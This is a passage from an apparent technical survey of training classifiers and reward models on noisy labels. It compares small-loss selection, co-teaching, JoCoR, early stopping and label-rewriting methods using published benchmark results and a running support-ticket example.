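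The method depends on the losses forming two humps. When Gui and colleagues added structured noise to CIFAR-10, in which only some classes have errors and those errors go to similar classes, the losses had an irregular shape instead. Arazo and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained network on Clothing1M, a million clothing photographs with real labelling errors, mostly between similar-looking garments. The network fit the wrong labels within one epoch, which limited what the mixture could detect. They reached just over 71% accuracy, compared with 69% for ordinary training and 72.2% for the best method at the time. They attribute the difficulty to the structure of the noise and a small learning rate. A deployed model that trains on corrections is also pre-trained, usually has a small learning rate and often receives structured errors, so it may have the same problem.

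### Margins averaged over training

A sample's loss can jump around between epochs, so a single reading may put it on the wrong side of any cutoff. Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, therefore average the margin over E epochs. If z_j(t) is the network's raw score for class j at epoch t, a sample's area under the margin is

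AUM = (1/E) · Σ_t [z_ỹ(t) − max_{j≠ỹ} z_j(t)].

If someone files a technical ticket under billing, each training update on that ticket raises its score for "billing", but updates from the many similar tickets with the right label raise its score for "technical". Its margin stays negative until the network memorises it. An unusual ticket with the right label may also start with a negative margin, but updates from other tickets counteract its own updates less, and its margin usually turns positive sooner.

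Zero would still be a poor cutoff, because on CIFAR-100 with 40% of the labels wrong, up to 40% of the correctly labelled images had a negative AUM. Pleiss and colleagues instead set the cutoff using samples they mislabel on purpose. They add a fake class to the K real ones and move a random 1/(K + 1) of the training samples into it. These samples share no pattern, so the network can fit their labels only by memorising them. Any other sample counts as mislabelled if its AUM is at or below the 99th percentile of the fake-class AUMs. They stop training before the first cut in the learning rate, usually about halfway through, then do a second run with different samples in the fake class so that they can check the ones they moved there in the first.

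With a hundred classes, the fake class takes up 1% of the data, but with two ticket queues it would take up a third. The planted errors also resemble only mistakes that a network has to memorise. If staff repeat a mistake on similar tickets, the network can learn it as a pattern, and those tickets can have an AUM well above the cutoff.

The method works well under uniform noise, which replaces labels at random. On CIFAR-10 with 40% noise, removing the flagged samples gave a test error of 12.5%, compared with 13.5% for co-teaching, 43.3% with no filter and 9.7% for a network trained only on the correct labels. At 80% noise, the error was 45.6%, much lower than co-teaching's 80.7% but much higher than the 12.6% that a perfect filter would have given.

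### Ranking within each observed label

Gui and colleagues' own method, RSL, still ranks samples by loss but changes how the ranking is done. It trains a network on all the data and records every sample's loss after each epoch. It then averages each sample's losses, ranks the samples separately for each observed label, as their theorem suggests, and trains a network on the samples with the lowest average losses in each group.

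If η_j is the share of wrong labels in group j, the method keeps this proportion of the group:

max{1 − (1 + β)η_j, (1 − β)(1 − η_j)}.

The safety margin β is normally 0.2, so the method discards somewhat more samples than the estimated number of mislabeled ones. On CIFAR-10 with 40% pairwise noise, raising β from 0 to 0.3 increased the accuracy of the full method from 85.2% to 90.8%. With the other kinds of noise, the best value was 0.2.

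Discarding more samples from one group than another can distort the balance of classes. Suppose there are 1,000 billing tickets and 1,000 technical ones, and staff send 300 of the billing tickets to the technical queue but make no other mistakes. The 700 tickets labelled "billing" are all correct, so the method keeps them. Of the 1,300 labelled "technical", 23% are wrong, and the formula keeps 940. The model would then learn from a third more technical tickets than billing ones, although the two are equally common. Cutting the technical group to 700 would restore the balance but discard another 240 samples, so Gui and colleagues keep 820, halfway between the two. This step requires estimates of each class's true frequency and noise rate.

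For a fair comparison, β was not used, and each method kept a fraction of the samples equal to the true fraction of correct labels. Selection precision on CIFAR-10 was as follows.

| Noise on CIFAR-10 | Labels actually wrong | Co-teaching | Average loss, one ranking | Average loss, ranked within each label (RSL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, nominally 50% | 45% | 92.25% | 94.59% | 94.65% |
| Pairwise, 40% | 40% | 81.36% | 84.60% | 84.68% |
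| Structured, 40% in five of the ten classes | 20% | 90.58% | 91.98% | 94.96% |

The second column makes the precision figures easier to judge. Selection reduced the share of wrong labels from 45% to about 8% where co-teaching's precision was 92.25%, but only from 20% to about 9% where it was 90.58%. Under pairwise noise, almost a fifth of the selected labels were still wrong. On CIFAR-100 with the same pairwise noise, precision was even lower, at 65.21% for co-teaching and 69.69% for RSL.

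Averaging the losses helped in every row, but ranking within each label made a real difference only under structured noise, where some groups contain many errors and others none. That gain probably depends on extra information. Keeping 80% of every group would have limited RSL's precision to about 90.5% even with a perfect ranking, so RSL must have used a separate noise rate for each label. Co-teaching had only the overall rate. A company would need to estimate the rate for each label from its own checks.

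RSL can also use the samples it rejects, because only their labels are in doubt. Gui and colleagues treat the rejected images as unlabelled and pass them to MixMatch, an existing method in which the network predicts a label from several altered copies of an image and then trains on that prediction. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88.2% to 93.4% under nominal 50% uniform noise, and from 87.9% to 91.2% under 40% structured noise. On CIFAR-100 with 40% pairwise noise, where the network had learned much less from the selected samples, accuracy rose by less than one point.

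### Correct labels with a high loss

The main drawback of small-loss selection is that it also discards correct labels on difficult or rare items. Yuan, Feng and Liu (2023), in *Late Stopping*, measured how often this happens. They ranked 45,000 training images, 40% of them wrongly labelled, by loss and counted the wrong labels among the 5,000 with the highest loss. They then repeated the count using their own ranking, based on how long the network takes to learn each label.

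| Data and noise | Wrong labels among the 5,000 with the highest loss | Wrong labels among the 5,000 learned last |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric | 91.54% | 99.94% |
| CIFAR-10, instance-dependent | 77.28% | 99.30% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric | 84.68% | 98.86% |
| CIFAR-100, instance-dependent | 42.56% | 91.76% |

If the images had been picked at random, 40% of them would have been mislabeled. In the last row, the loss was barely better than chance, and a filter that dropped those 5,000 images would have discarded almost 2,900 correct labels. This row is the most relevant to human corrections because real human errors also depend on the item, though the noise in it was still artificial.

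Yuan and colleagues rank samples by when the network learns them, meaning the first epoch by which it has predicted the observed label k times in a row. Training runs well past the usual stopping point, until only a small share of the samples is still unlearned. The method drops those samples, trains a new network on the rest, and repeats until it has removed the expected number of mislabeled samples, so it too needs the noise rate. On CIFAR-100 with instance-dependent noise, 23,979 of the 27,000 images it kept had correct labels, and test accuracy was 59.3%, compared with 45.7% for co-teaching. Training on CIFAR-100 took 9.5 hours instead of 3.3. The wrong labels that remained were mostly on images that look like typical members of the wrong class. When Yuan and colleagues gave those images their true labels, the network took longer to learn them than it had taken to learn the wrong ones.

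Losing difficult samples does not always hurt, however. When Pleiss and colleagues removed 13% of the ordinary CIFAR-100 training set, with no added errors, test error fell by 1.2 points. With 20% artificial noise, the network trained on their selection had a slightly lower error (34.5%) than one trained on every correct label (35.5%). Some of the discarded images were presumably so ambiguous that training on them increased the error. But these error rates are averages over a test set with equally many images in each class, and they could hide a loss of accuracy on rare kinds of item, which worries Yuan and colleagues.

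*When the Small-Loss Trick is Not Enough* (Chelouche, Lachaize and colleagues, 2024) reports a case with real human labels, in which sewer inspectors record the defects they see in camera images. One image can have several defects, so each possible defect is a separate yes-or-no label. The researchers first tested co-teaching on aerial photographs with 17 yes-or-no labels each, 20% of them wrong. They scored each network by mean average precision, which measures how well it ranks images that have a given feature above those that do not. When they flipped labels at random, co-teaching raised the score from 49.0% to 72.8%. When they instead removed half of the "present" labels and added an equal number of false ones, co-teaching raised it only from 40.1% to 41.9%, while a perfect filter would have reached 78.5%. However many labels the filter discarded, the share of correct labels among those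 it kept levelled off just under 85%, compared with 80% before filtering.

The ideal-network argument from the previous section suggests a reason. Under the second kind of noise, when a feature is present, people in effect record it only half the time, so the ideal network gives it a probability of 0.5. A correct "present" label and a wrong "absent" label on a similar photograph both have a loss of 0.69, so no single cutoff can keep the correct label and discard the wrong one. The researchers used a different loss from cross-entropy, so the exact numbers would differ, but the same problem would arise for rare features.

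Co-teaching scored slightly lower than using no filter (55.7% against 56.0%) on about 249,000 real sewer images, evaluated on a set that experts had relabelled. Chelouche and colleagues' method, which gives each defect its own discard rate and also replaces some doubtful labels, raised the score to 56.6%. Separate discard rates did not reliably help on their own. On a set of forest photographs, adding them to co-teaching lowered the score from 28.5% to 24.6%, but adding them to a version that also replaced labels raised it from 36.0% to 42.6%.

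In a similar approach from astronomy, *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) trains networks to tell real events in the sky, such as supernovae, from camera and processing artefacts. The "real" examples are simulated and almost certainly labelled correctly, but the "artefact" examples are ordinary telescope detections, which include some unidentified real events. When the wrong labels are all in the artefact class, a single discard rate can throw out informative examples of real events. The paper therefore sets a separate rate for each class and ranks losses within it.

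With 35% of the "artefact" labels wrong, class-specific co-teaching reached 87.1% accuracy, compared with 83.1% for ordinary co-teaching. With 25% wrong, the two were about equal, and with 15% wrong, the ordinary version was more accurate (89.9% against 88.3%). At 15%, the class-specific version also found only 84% of the supernova detections it was meant to protect, while the ordinary version found 92%.

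Class-specific rates also cannot protect a rare kind of item inside a common class. If most billing tickets are requests for invoices, a ticket about a double charge after an update will have one of the highest losses in the billing group, so the filter will discard it even if its label is correct.

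## Two networks that select samples for each other

A network that selects its own training samples tends to repeat its mistakes. If it selects a mislabeled sample, training lowers that sample's loss, so the network selects it again in the next epoch. If it rejects an unusual but correctly labeled sample, it never trains on that sample, so the loss stays high and the network rejects it again. Han and colleagues compare this to students who struggle to see the errors in their own exam papers. Their remedy, co-teaching, trains two networks, each on the small-loss samples the other selects.

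The idea comes from co-training, which Blum and Mitchell published in 1998 and in which two classifiers use separate sets of features, such as a ticket's text and the customer's account history. In co-teaching, both networks have the same architecture and receive the same input, and they differ only because they start from different random weights.

### The co-teaching algorithm

Call the networks f and g, with weights w_f and w_g. At the start of each epoch, the algorithm shuffles the training data and divides it into batches. For each batch it then takes four steps:

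1. Compute every sample's loss under f, and put the share R(t) with the lowest losses on a list D_f.
2. Do the same under g to get a list D_g.
3. Update f on g's list: w_f ← w_f − η∇ℓ(f, D_g), where η is the learning rate.
4. Update g on f's list: w_g ← w_g − η∇ℓ(g, D_f).

After each epoch, the algorithm lowers R(t) according to the schedule in the previous section. In step 3, f trains on the samples g selected but computes the loss and gradient from its own predictions, so g affects only which labels f learns from.

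Suppose a technical ticket says "the invoice page won't load" and a clerk files it under billing. Because of its random start, f happens to give "billing" a probability of 0.55, a loss of 0.60, while g gives it 0.30, a loss of 1.20. If the cutoff in a typical batch is a loss of about 0.80, f selects the ticket and g does not. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

A single network in f's position would train on the ticket. Its probability for "billing" might rise to 0.60, which would lower the loss to 0.51 and make the ticket more likely to be selected again in the next epoch. The network's predictions for similar tickets would also shift towards "billing", so other misfiled tickets would be more likely to pass the filter.

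In the pair, g trains on f's selection instead. This raises g's probability for "billing" to 0.36, but the loss is still 1.02, so g does not select the ticket for f. Meanwhile, f trains on g's selection, mostly correctly filed tickets about pages that won't load. This lowers f's probability for "billing" on the misfiled ticket to 0.48 and then to 0.40. The loss is now 0.92, so f stops selecting the ticket, and neither network trains on it any more.

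If g's probability instead reaches 0.46 before f's has fallen far enough, the loss under g is 0.78 and g starts passing the ticket to f. From then on, each network reinforces the other's mistake. Co-teaching therefore slows the loop but cannot rule it out. Han and colleagues left any theoretical guarantee to future work.

### Which samples the related methods use

Several methods use one or two networks in a similar way but train on different samples.

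| Method | Samples that network f trains on |
|---|---|
| MentorNet, self-paced version | Those with the lowest loss under f itself (there is no g) |
| Decoupling | Those for which f and g predict different classes, whatever the loss |
| Co-teaching | Those with the lowest loss under g |
| Co-teaching+ | Among those for which f and g predict different classes, the ones with the lowest loss under g |
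| JoCoR | Those with the lowest joint loss, which combines both networks' losses with a penalty for disagreeing |

In its full form, MentorNet trains a separate network in advance to choose samples for the main one. Without clean labels to train that separate network, MentorNet needs a fixed rule, such as selecting samples with small losses. Han and colleagues used this self-paced version in their comparison, so the MentorNet results there show how a single network performs when it selects its own samples.

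Decoupling trains the two networks only on samples where their predictions disagree. This selection rule doesn't use the observed label, so it can't filter out wrong labels. Han and colleagues found that its selection precision was the same as with no filter.

### What happens when the networks converge

Co-teaching depends on f and g making different mistakes, but the two networks grow more alike as they train. In *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2019) trained pairs of small networks on MNIST and tracked the distance between their predicted probabilities. The distance shrank steadily under co-teaching, while the networks often stayed apart under Decoupling's rule. If f and g gave identical outputs, D_f and D_g would be the same, and each network would again train on its own selections. In the example above, two networks that both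 gave "billing" a probability of 0.55 would each pass the misfiled ticket to the other.

If a company used co-teaching to update a deployed model and started f and g as two copies of that model, the two networks would be identical from the first batch. Both would give the correction on the double-charge ticket a probability of 0.1 and would probably reject it.

Yu and colleagues designed Co-teaching+ to keep the two networks different from each other. In each batch, the method first discards every sample on which f and g agree, and the networks then exchange small-loss samples from the rest. This can leave few samples for training. If f and g disagree on 30 of 128 samples and the assumed noise rate is 80%, each network trains on only six.

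Wei, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Combating Noisy Labels by Agreement*, found that this can matter a great deal. On MNIST with 80% symmetric noise, Co-teaching+ averaged 58.9% accuracy over five runs, with a standard deviation of almost 15 points, while co-teaching averaged 79.7%. On CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise, Co-teaching+ reached 57.1% and co-teaching 71.3%. Yu and colleagues had found Co-teaching+ more accurate in the same CIFAR-10 setting, using a smaller network and applying the disagreement rule only after 20 epochs. Gui and colleagues tested both methods on CIFAR-10 with 40% pairwise noise, where Co-teaching+ reached 81.5% and co-teaching 71.8%. It is hard to say which of the two is better in general.

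Wei and colleagues' own method, JoCoR, pushes the networks together instead. It trains both on one joint loss:

ℓ(x) = (1 − λ) · [−log p_f(ỹ | x) − log p_g(ỹ | x)] + λ · [KL(p_f ‖ p_g) + KL(p_g ‖ p_f)]

The first bracket is the sum of the two cross-entropy losses. The second bracket contains two Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how far one set of probabilities is from another and are zero when the two are identical. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of this agreement term. Both networks then train on the samples with the lowest joint loss.

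Suppose f and g give the observed label "billing" probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 on one ticket, and 0.96 and 0.5 on another. The cross-entropy losses sum to 0.73 for both tickets, because 0.8 × 0.6 and 0.96 × 0.5 are equal. The agreement term is 0.20 for the first ticket and 1.46 for the second. With λ = 0.5 the joint losses are 0.47 and 1.10, so JoCoR would select the first ticket over the second because the networks roughly agree on it. Wei and colleagues reason that two networks are likely to agree on a label when it is right and unlikely to when it is wrong.

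In Wei and colleagues' tests, JoCoR did better than co-teaching in all twelve settings with artificial noise, by as much as nine points on CIFAR-100 with 20% symmetric noise. This counts against the view that the networks must stay different, since JoCoR deliberately makes them similar. They also tried the joint loss without the agreement term (λ = 0). Its accuracy was about the same as co-teaching's and fell in the same way later in training, whereas the full method's accuracy hardly fell on MNIST. The agreement term may work mainly by making memorisation harder, because the networks can fit a wrong label without a penalty only if both make the same wrong prediction. However, the comparison favours JoCoR somewhat, because Wei and colleagues chose λ from 19 values using a clean validation set.

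### How much the second network helped

In their original experiments, Han and colleagues trained each method for 200 epochs and averaged its test accuracy over the last ten. These are the MNIST results:

| Noise on MNIST | Standard training | Correction through T | Decoupling | MentorNet | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% pairwise | 56.52% | 0.24% | 58.03% | 80.88% | 87.63% |
| 50% symmetric | 66.05% | 79.61% | 81.15% | 90.05% | 91.32% |
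| 20% symmetric | 94.05% | 98.80% | 95.70% | 96.70% | 97.25% |

Under pairwise noise, 55% of the labels were correct, and standard training reached about the same accuracy. Filtering with one network, as in MentorNet, added 24 points, and using a second network, as in co-teaching, added almost seven more. Under symmetric noise, the second network added about a point or less. Both methods had about the same selection precision in that case, so co-teaching's small advantage did not come from picking cleaner samples.

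At 20% symmetric noise, correcting the loss with an estimated noise transition matrix T worked better than co-teaching, without discarding any data. Under pairwise noise, the same method reached only 0.24% accuracy, far below the 10% that guessing would give, so the network must have consistently assigned nearly every digit to a wrong class. The estimate of T was probably so far off that it made the wrong labels look like the usual ones for each class.

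The second network helped most on CIFAR-10 with 45% pairwise noise, where accuracy rose from 58.1% with MentorNet to 72.6% with co-teaching. On CIFAR-100 with the same noise, co-teaching reached 34.8%, less than three points above standard training. All these results assume that the noise rate is known. When it isn't, Han and colleagues suggest inferring it from a validation set.

The second network helped even less when the wrongly labelled items belonged to none of the classes. Yu and colleagues replaced 40% of the CIFAR-10 training images with pictures from other datasets and kept the old labels. Standard training reached between 56% and 63% accuracy, depending on where the pictures came from. MentorNet reached 79.3% to 79.7%, and co-teaching 79.4% to 80.1%. Almost all the benefit came from filtering by loss, which needs only one network.

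Chen, Shen and colleagues tested co-teaching on real labeling errors in *Boosting Co-teaching with Compression Regularization for Label Noise* (2021). They used ANIMAL-10N, a set of photographs of ten easily confused animals in which an estimated 8% of the labels are wrong. They first trained two networks normally until they converged, then fine-tuned them with co-teaching for 30 epochs, and found this more stable than tuning the usual schedule. Accuracy rose from 79.4% for one network to 82.2% for the two networks' combined predictions, so some of the gain may come from combining predictions rather than from filtering.

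### Early stopping as a rival

Averaging over the last ten of 200 epochs puts standard training at a disadvantage, because by then the network has memorised many of the wrong labels. In Han and colleagues' MNIST runs, its accuracy rose to a high level and then declined. Stopping near the peak would have produced a much better network without any filtering.

Gui and colleagues held out 5,000 of the 50,000 training images and reported test accuracy both at the epoch with the highest accuracy on those held-out images and at the last epoch.

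| Data and noise | Standard, best epoch | Standard, last epoch | Co-teaching, best epoch | Co-teaching, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, structured, 40% in five classes | 86.57% | 75.76% | 80.59% | 77.81% |
| CIFAR-10, pairwise, 40% | 83.20% | 56.12% | 78.18% | 71.76% |
| CIFAR-10, uniform, nominally 50% | 84.85% | 55.24% | 85.14% | 85.09% |
| CIFAR-100, pairwise, 40% | 45.70% | 44.44% | 50.44% | 48.83% |
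| CIFAR-100, uniform, nominally 40% | 53.00% | 41.96% | 63.65% | 63.23% |

Under structured noise, co-teaching was two points better at the last epoch and six points worse at the best one. Its selections help explain why. With 20% of labels wrong and a selection precision of 90.58%, co-teaching kept between seven and eight wrong labels per 100 training samples and discarded the same number of correct ones. The correctly labeled samples it discarded were probably harder than average, and a network that trains on every sample and stops early enough still learns from them.

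When each method was judged at its best epoch, standard training beat co-teaching in ten of the 13 noise settings on CIFAR-10, but co-teaching won in seven of the eight on CIFAR-100. This is probably because a network takes longer to learn a hundred classes from 450 images each, and starts memorising wrong labels before it has learned the harder classes. Early stopping then either ends training before the network learns those classes or lets it memorise some wrong labels, whereas a network trained on filtered samples can keep learning.

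The comparison also depends on whether the held-out labels are clean. If they are, early stopping has an advantage, but a company would have to pay to verify those labels. If they contain the same errors as the training labels, early stopping can still work, as it did in Baygorrea and Gomes's tests with symmetric noise. But on the lockout tickets, it would select the network that has best learned the staff's mistake.

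Co-teaching also needs some verified labels to set its discard rate. The 200 tickets that a supervisor rechecks for that purpose could serve as a small validation set instead. At an accuracy of about 85%, the standard error on 200 tickets is 2.5 points, so a fall from 87% to 76% would be noticeable but a fall of two points would not.

Early stopping was less effective on the clothing photographs in Clothing1M, where the label errors are real. Wei and colleagues used 14,000 clean images to choose the best epoch for each method. Standard training reached 67.2% accuracy at its best epoch and 64.7% at the last, co-teaching 69.2% and 68.5%, and JoCoR 70.3% and 69.8%. Stopping at the best epoch removed about half of co-teaching's advantage over standard training. Co-teaching+ reached only 59.3% at its best epoch, well below standard training.

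### Reward models that review each other's data

Developers of language models often train a reward model, which gives a score to each possible response, on pairs of responses that people have compared. Each label says which response a person preferred, so the simplest error is a flipped pair. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the usual loss on a pair is

−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

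where y₁ is the response recorded as preferred, y₂ is the other one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This is cross-entropy with two classes, and the difference between the scores plays the part of the margin. If the model scores one response two points above the other, the loss is 0.13 when the label agrees and 2.13 when someone has flipped it.

*Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) applies co-teaching to this problem under the name Collaborative Reward Modeling. Two reward models, each built on a three-billion-parameter language model, exchange the lowest-loss pairs in each batch. The method also adds a curriculum that sorts the pairs from the largest score difference to the smallest at the start of each epoch, so both models see the easy ones first. Zhang and colleagues argue that this keeps the models at a similar level, because a model that has fallen behind would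 pass its errors to the other.

They trained on HH-RLHF, a collection of human judgements about pairs of replies from an AI assistant, and flipped 20% or 40% of the judgements at random. The discard rate was 20% for the first two columns below and 30% for the last. The table gives the share of pairs in RewardBench, a separate test set, that each version ranked correctly.

| Version | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
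|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 66.53% | 65.78% | 64.42% |
| One model that filters by its own loss | 71.24% | 70.39% | 67.56% |
| One model with the curriculum and no filter | 73.72% | 72.62% | 71.50% |
| Two models that exchange pairs, no curriculum | 75.06% | 74.11% | 72.25% |
| Two models that exchange pairs, with the curriculum | 77.63% | 76.19% | 74.36% |

The fourth row is essentially co-teaching. At 40% flips it scores 4.7 points above the model that filters its own data, which is good evidence that the exchange helps. But reordering the data without discarding any came within a point of co-teaching at that noise rate. The benefit was also smaller on held-out pairs from HH-RLHF, where the full method reached 61.1% at 40% flips and standard training reached 60.0%. Errors in those test labels may hide part of the improvement, since Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that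 20% to 30% of the original preferences are unreliable. If a quarter of the labels were already wrong, flipping 40% at random would leave 45% wrong.

Exchanging data helps more than simply combining two models. Without added flips, two reward models that had exchanged data scored 76.4% and 77.6% individually, while an ensemble of two separately trained models scored 68.8%. A company would therefore need to run only one of the models after training. Two three-billion-parameter models also did better than a single seven-billion-parameter model from the same family (77.2% against 73.0%), using roughly similar resources for training.

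In Zhang and colleagues' results, pairing models from different families gave a small and inconsistent benefit, even though such models differ far more than two random starts do. A Llama model paired with a Qwen model of the same size scored 78.8%, slightly more than two Llamas (77.6%) or two Qwens (77.2%). Among larger models, the mixed pair scored 85.1%, less than two Qwens (86.2%).

Co-teaching looked weaker when Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used it as a baseline in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. They converted ratings of single responses into high or low labels and flipped 20% of the labels in each direction, in both the training and the validation data. They then trained small networks on a frozen language model's representation of each text and measured the networks' mean squared error against unaltered test labels.

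| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| Co-teaching | 0.080 | 0.116 | 0.082 |
| Label Wave | 0.069 | 0.110 | 0.067 |
| Pan and colleagues' method | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

Co-teaching reduced the error by 3% to 8%. Label Wave, the rule mentioned earlier that stops training when the network's predictions are most stable, reduced it by 8% to 25% without filtering any samples. Standard training already included a simpler form of early stopping based on the noisy validation labels, which may be why co-teaching had little left to improve. Another possible reason is that both of its networks used the same frozen representation and could differ only in a few small layers, so they may have made nearly the same selections from the start.

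Pan and colleagues' own method compares each label with the model's predictions for similar texts and leaves out a fixed share of the labels, choosing those that fit worst. It uses more information than a single sample's loss, but it also assumes that correct labels fit the general pattern better than wrong ones.

### Errors that both networks learn

A second network can catch the first network's mistakes only if it doesn't make the same ones. Suppose each network wrongly selects 10% of the misfiled tickets. If their mistakes were independent, both would select only 1% of them. If the mistakes come from a pattern in the labels, both networks select almost the same 10%, and exchanging lists changes almost nothing. Starting the networks from different random weights does little to prevent this. When Arpit and colleagues trained a network from 100 different starting points, it got many of the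 same real images wrong in nearly every run.

Staff choose "technical" for nine out of ten lockout tickets, so f and g both learn to give "technical" a probability of about 0.9 on them. The wrong label then has a loss of 0.11, and the right one, "billing", has a loss of 2.30. Under co-teaching, each network passes the wrongly filed tickets to the other and leaves out the correctly filed ones. JoCoR selects the same tickets, and its agreement term doesn't flag the error because the networks agree. Co-teaching+ drops all the lockout tickets because both networks predict "technical", so the mistaken rule stays in place.

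More training data would not help, because both networks would move closer to the same frequencies. If one staff member knows the rule and moves a lockout ticket to billing, that correction is the best evidence in the data that the other staff are wrong, but both networks would discard it.

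## Rewriting doubtful labels

Small-loss selection discards a whole sample when only its label is in doubt. Label correction keeps the sample but replaces its observed label with a model's estimate, or blends the two. We call this change a rewrite to distinguish it from a human correction. A correct rewrite recovers a training example that a filter would have discarded, but a wrong one trains the model on its own mistake. If the observed label came from a person correcting the model, a wrong rewrite also undoes that correction.

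### Mixing the label with the prediction

The simplest method is bootstrapping, which Reed, Lee and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping*. The network trains towards a weighted mix of the observed label and its own prediction:

target_k = β · ỹ_k + (1 − β) · q_k.

Here ỹ_k is 1 if k is the observed label and 0 otherwise, and β is the weight of the observed label. In the soft version, q_k is the network's current probability for class k. In the hard version, q_k is 1 for the class with the highest current probability and 0 for the others. On MNIST, a β of 0.95 worked best for the soft version and 0.8 for the hard one.

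The effect is easiest to see in the gradient. For cross-entropy with a fixed target, the gradient on a class's raw score is the model's probability for that class minus the target. A negative gradient means the update raises the score. On the double-charge ticket, the model gives "billing" a probability of 0.1, and a staff member corrects the label to "billing".

| Training target | Target for "billing" | Gradient on the "billing" score |
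|---|---|---|
| Observed label alone | 1 | −0.900 |
| Soft bootstrapping, β = 0.95 | 0.955 | −0.855 |
| Hard bootstrapping, β = 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.700 |
| Hard bootstrapping, β = 0.05 | 0.05 | +0.050 |

The last row uses an extreme β to show when the correction backfires. When the observed label's weight is lower than the probability the model already gives it, the update makes "billing" less likely.

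Soft bootstrapping has very little effect. Its target moves with the prediction, so the gradient is β times the ordinary one whether the label is right or wrong, which is much like lowering the learning rate by 5%. If the training code also differentiates through the target, an extra term pushes the network towards the class it already predicts, but on this ticket that only changes the gradient from −0.855 to −0.845.

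Hard bootstrapping does treat samples differently, depending on whether the label matches the model's prediction. Whether the staff member was right has no effect. A label that matches the prediction keeps its full target of 1, while a label that contradicts it gets 0.8. If similar tickets with the same correction raise the probability of "billing" above one half, the prediction changes and the correction's target rises to 1. Without such support, the target stays at 0.8.

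The results fit this analysis. On a set of faces labelled with emotions, Reed and colleagues reached 85.3% accuracy with ordinary training, 85.6% with soft bootstrapping and 86.8% with hard bootstrapping. The gain was much larger for a system that finds people in photographs, where the training labels left out many of the people. Hard bootstrapping raised its average precision from 30.9% to 44.6%. But an older method, which ignored the four most confident detections in each image when computing the loss, reached 44.1%. Most of the benefit therefore came from no longer penalizing the network for finding unlabelled people, and rewriting the labels added little. Reed and colleagues also warned that too much scepticism about the labels could produce "a delusional agent".

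### Replacing the label with past predictions

Bootstrapping keeps the observed label in the target until the end of training, so under heavy noise the wrong labels continue to do harm. Tanaka, Ikami and colleagues (2018), in *Joint Optimization Framework for Learning with Noisy Labels*, replace every label instead. On CIFAR-10 their method works as follows:

1. Train a network on the observed labels for 70 epochs at a high learning rate.
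2. Continue to epoch 200, and after each epoch replace every label with the network's average predicted probabilities over the last ten epochs.
3. Train a new network on the final labels.

The high learning rate keeps the network from memorising noisy labels. With symmetric noise, test accuracy stayed high throughout training at a rate of 0.2 but declined at 0.02. Developers usually update a deployed model with a low learning rate, which removes this protection.

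Rewriting every label creates two problems that ordinary training does not have. The network could reach zero loss by assigning every item to one class and rewriting all the labels to match, so Tanaka and colleagues add a loss term that keeps the average prediction close to the known class frequencies. Training would also stall when the target equals the prediction, because the gradient is then zero, so they add a second term that rewards confident predictions.

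Yi and Wu (2019), in *Probabilistic End-to-end Noise Correction for Learning with Noisy Labels*, present a gentler version called PENCIL. It stores a set of adjustable scores for each sample, converts them into a label distribution d, and updates the scores by gradient descent along with the network's weights. The loss pulls d towards the network's prediction p with weight 1/K, where K is the number of classes, and towards the observed label ỹ with weight α. If the prediction stayed fixed, d would settle where these pulls cancel out:

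d = (p + Kα · ỹ) / (1 + Kα).

With two queues and α = 0.1, the probability of "billing" in the double-charge ticket's label would fall from almost 1 to (0.1 + 0.2)/1.2 = 0.25. PENCIL is therefore close to bootstrapping with a weight of only one sixth on the observed label, except that PENCIL changes the label gradually. Yi and Wu then freeze the labels and fine-tune the network on them.

In *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption* (2020), Chen, Ye and colleagues propose SEAL, a method for instance-dependent noise. They noticed that the network's probability for the true class of a mislabelled image can rise and fall several times before the network settles on the wrong label, and that the epoch at which this happens varies widely between images. No single epoch is therefore a good time to take the predictions, so SEAL averages them over the whole of training, trains a new network on the averages,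 and can repeat the process. Suppose a network gives a misfiled ticket's true queue a probability of 0.8 for 60 epochs and, after memorising the mistake, 0.1 for another 40. The average is 0.52, so the new label slightly favours the true queue. *SELC* (2022) reports higher accuracy than SEAL at every rate of instance-dependent noise tested, using a method that also combines predictions from different epochs.

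SELFIE, which Song, Kim and Lee published in 2019, rewrites fewer labels. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) classifies it as a hybrid of sample selection and loss correction. SELFIE keeps the labels of small-loss samples and checks the network's recent predictions for the rest. If the network has predicted the same class nearly every time, SELFIE uses that class as the label, and otherwise it leaves the sample out. For example, it would relabel a ticket as "technical" if the network had predicted that class in all of the last ten epochs, but not if it had done so in only six. The rule works when stable predictions are usually right, but a deployed model's predictions on familiar tickets are stable even when they are wrong.

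DivideMix, by Li, Socher and Hoi (2020), combines rewriting with the exchange between two networks. Each network fits a mixture model to the losses and uses it to divide the data for the other into samples whose labels are probably right and samples whose labels are probably wrong. DivideMix replaces the probably wrong labels with the average of both networks' predictions on altered copies of the samples. Both networks then train on blends of pairs of samples, a technique called mixup. If a blend is 0.7 of one image and 0.3 of another, their labels are combined in the same proportions.

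### Changing the loss and leaving the label alone

Some methods never rewrite a label but can have a similar effect. Liu, Niles-Weed and colleagues proposed one in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020). They add a term to the cross-entropy:

loss = −log p(ỹ | x) + λ · log(1 − Σ_k p_k m_k),

where m is a running average of the network's past predictions for the sample. The added term falls as the current prediction p comes to agree with m. *Using Early-Learning Regularization to Classify Real-World Noisy Data* (2021) explains that it relies on the early phase of training, before memorisation. The term is essential. When the researchers kept the running averages but used them as ordinary cross-entropy targets, the averages eventually fitted the wrong labels too.

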